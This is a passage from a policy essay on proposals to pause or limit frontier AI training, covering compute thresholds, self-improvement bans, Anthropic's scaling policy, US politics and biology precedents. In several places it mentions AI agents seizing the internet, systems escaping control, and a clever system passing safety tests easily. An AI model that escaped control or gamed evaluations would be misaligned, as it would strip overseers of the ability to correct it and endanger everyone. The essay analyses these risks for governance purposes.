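The American bills could take effect without another country's consent, but a treaty deals better with an AI takeover, which would endanger everyone wherever the system was built. The two approaches can also support each other. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make an international ban an aim of American policy, and a government that already inspects its own companies would find it easier to let others inspect them too.

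### Why compute is easier to control than knowledge

Governments can regulate compute because frontier training needs many specialised chips. This activity is detectable because the data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable because suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular customers, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, since inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

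The necessary equipment also comes from a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies would have far fewer businesses to regulate than if it had to watch every AI developer.

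Recent experience with export controls is less encouraging. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China. They put the company on a trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after a scandal about its links with Nvidia's chief executive. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that the government addressed only that month.

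These failures concern enforcement, and governments could fix some of them. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. But a chip's location does not show what a customer is doing with it. Enforcing a training limit would require cloud companies to identify customers who use many chips for a long time, including those who divide one run among several providers.

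### How better methods weaken a compute limit

A fixed limit becomes easier to avoid as researchers learn to get the same result with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. At sixfold a year, it will take only about 4.6 × 10²².

| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples yearly | Operations needed if efficiency grows sixfold yearly |
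|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

A limit can still delay a dangerous system. Nobody knows how many operations a system capable of takeover would need, but suppose it is 10²⁷ with today's methods, a hundred times the House bill's limit. If better methods cut the operations needed threefold each year, developers could build the system under an unchanged limit of 10²⁵ after a little over four years. If the cut were sixfold, they could do so after about two and a half. If the system needed only 10²⁶ operations today, the delay would be about two years at the slower rate and one and a quarter at the faster.

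The House bill would let the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. To keep up with a threefold annual improvement, the secretary would have to cut it by two-thirds each time. As the threshold fell, the rule would cover smaller companies and eventually some university laboratories, many of them doing harmless work. A compute limit is therefore more suitable for a pause of a few years than for a permanent ban.

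Other bills would be harder to update. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could change that definition only if both houses of Congress approved, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July version of FRONTIER would let officials raise the compute threshold by rule, as the Office of Rep. Trahan explained. Raising it would spare companies that pose little risk, but the bill still wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

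The AI Kill Switch Act instead uses the cost of training, set at more than $100 million in US cloud prices. This threshold is easy to understand, but it becomes outdated even faster than a count of operations. If computing prices halved over two years while efficiency tripled each year, $100 million would then buy the equivalent of 18 times as much training. A spending threshold suits a law meant for the largest companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intended, but it is a poor way to detect a particular level of danger.

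Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, so regulators need capability tests as well as a compute limit. They can use compute to identify the projects that need attention before training, and later use the tests to check whether the limit was too high.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

Several proposals would regulate a particular activity instead of an amount of compute. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state would also require independent testing during training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a federal bill to ban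 self-improving AI until safeguards exist.

This trigger makes sense because a company could use AI to improve its methods quickly without a single enormous training run. But a ban on AI working "without human input" would be easy to avoid, since a company could have one employee approve each change after a few seconds' thought. A better rule would specify which decisions people must make and how much time and information they must have, or limit how much of the research AI may do. Inspectors would need to see the company's internal records to enforce either version.

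### Calls to slow every developer

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for AI to progress slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had also argued for slowing down in 2026. Amodei feared that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

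In his November proposals, Amodei added risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds it must meet before moving on to a more capable model. These would apply early enough to help prevent a takeover. He still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can probably build it safely.

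Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, once committed the company to unilaterally stop developing them if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with one that depends partly on its competitors, and it no longer promised to pause if it did not have a significant lead. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

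That argument is reasonable when a rival would build an equally dangerous system soon afterwards. But every leading company can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. A law can solve this among American companies by making them stop together. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore a better argument for a binding rule than for leaving the decision to companies.

Anthropic can still accept shorter delays. Amodei said in November that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company with a lead of several months can probably stay competitive after a delay of six weeks, but a two-year pause would be much longer than its lead.

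Critics doubt that Anthropic will support the laws its chief executive, Amodei, describes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the company had so far backed only one federal bill, which did little of what Amodei proposed (Common Dreams). Under that draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Such a rule might stop a model that is about to cause a disaster, but it could not easily stop a company from training one that nobody understands yet.

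Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so an official approval might only make a dangerous model look safe. This is a serious problem for Amodei's proposals, but less of one for a temporary limit on all frontier training, because officials would not have to tell safe models from dangerous ones. However, they would also have to stop many safe projects.

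### President Trump's opposition

President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". At the United Nations in September, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A national pause is therefore unlikely while he is president, and a treaty is even less likely because his administration would have to negotiate it.

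Congress could override a presidential veto, but it would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* explains. From January the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if all of them supported a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks measures against the theft of model weights or the smuggling of chips could attract that much support. He doubts that rules strong enough to slow the race could win enough votes without another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack.

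Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

The US government might not need a new law to make American AI companies slow down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the government could already do this with little preparation. A reader of the project's blog replied that no existing statute mentions training runs or capability limits. Officials would probably have to use the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Supreme Court has refused to let presidents use the latter for peacetime tariffs.

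The government's export controls in June forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so officials have some power over AI companies. But those controls restricted access to finished models. The legal basis for ordering a company to stop training is uncertain, and the company could challenge the order in court, which is a weakness in a rule that has to work the first time.

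### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work before anyone was hurt. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking other researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying new genes might spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. Researchers generally complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

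Some of those precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as most of the experiments proved safer than people had feared. The pause therefore had a clear purpose and end, since researchers stopped for long enough to design safeguards and then learned from cautious experiments.

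A more recent example concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had previously hoped to build mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

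Mirror bacteria are closer to the takeover case, because nobody could recall an organism that was already spreading. The warning came at least a decade before anyone expected to make such bacteria, and people acted on theory and knowledge of ordinary biology instead of waiting for a small disaster. But this restraint hasn't been tested yet, since no laboratory could build the organism.

A pause would be harder for AI than in either of these cases. Berg's colleagues worked in a small field and depended largely on public money, whereas AI companies have investors and customers who expect better models. Biologists who give up mirror bacteria can still study mirror molecules and make medicines from them, but AI companies expect to earn a great deal from the same abilities that might become dangerous.

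Biologists could also describe what they wanted to stop. A laboratory can tell whether it is building a mirror bacterium, but nobody knows how much compute or which combination of abilities would let an AI take over. Berg's colleagues could weaken their bacteria before resuming their experiments. AI developers can test weaker models, but this does not tell them enough about a model that is dangerous because it is stronger. An AI pause might have to last much longer than the recombinant DNA pause before anyone knew how to continue safely.

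### What a pause would cost

A pause delays the benefits of AI as well as the danger. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year through new medicines, and a pause delayed this by two years. Two million people would die whom the medicines would have saved. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than that, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a pause, and other benefits of AI, which would weaken it.

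A pause would not achieve even a 0.025-point reduction in risk just by delaying the technology. The risk would fall only if researchers used the time to improve safety or governments used it to agree on a limit. A pause could even increase the risk if companies spent the time collecting chips and designing better methods, then trained a far more capable model as soon as the pause ended. Congress could reduce this danger by ending a pause in stages, with a limit on how much more capable each new model may be than the last.

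An American pause could make everyone less safe if another country built the same system with less care. Casar says this is why people in the technology industry have opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry regulates itself according to its own tolerance for risk, which is true but does not address the concern about foreign developers.

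Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, America can pause for a while without falling behind. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers, were only about four months behind the leading closed models in May, so the pause may have to last months instead of years. Some of those developers may depend on American models for training data or ideas, in which case a pause would slow them too. A short American pause could give diplomats time to negotiate, but a long one would need other countries to join.

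Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement is less ambitious than a treaty to halt training, but inspections would be useful for any later limit. Each country would have some reason to accept them, since neither benefits if the other loses control of a superhuman system. The difficulty is proving compliance without revealing military or commercial secrets.

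A pause could also concentrate power. Like a licence for release, it could protect established companies and let officials reward friends. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help with both measures. Under a treaty, a few governments might control most of the world's advanced computing. The treaty could give countries outside the coalition access to the benefits of existing AI and a say in when the halt ends.

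However, unrestricted development could concentrate power even more. The first company to control a superhuman system might gain an advantage that no court or competitor could take away, and if the system escaped control, people would lose power altogether. The danger of a powerful regulator is better addressed by restricting what the regulator can do than by letting a company gain much greater power with little oversight.

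Rules made before anyone understands the danger may also target the wrong thing. Legislators could limit large training runs and then find that the danger comes from thousands of smaller models working together. A department could spend years enforcing tests that a clever system passes easily. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that superintelligence may never arrive in the form legislators imagine, while the restrictions would do harm from the start.

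This is a reason to prefer rules that officials can revise, provided they can both loosen and tighten them. The House bill's yearly adjustment could loosen a limit that proved too strict or tighten one that better methods had weakened. Its permanent ban would be much harder to change, so the definition needs more care than the pause threshold. Wiblin recommends drafting strong legislation now, while people have time to think, because Congress may have to act within days of the next serious incident. An early draft could still rest on mistaken assumptions, but the drafters would have had time to look for them.
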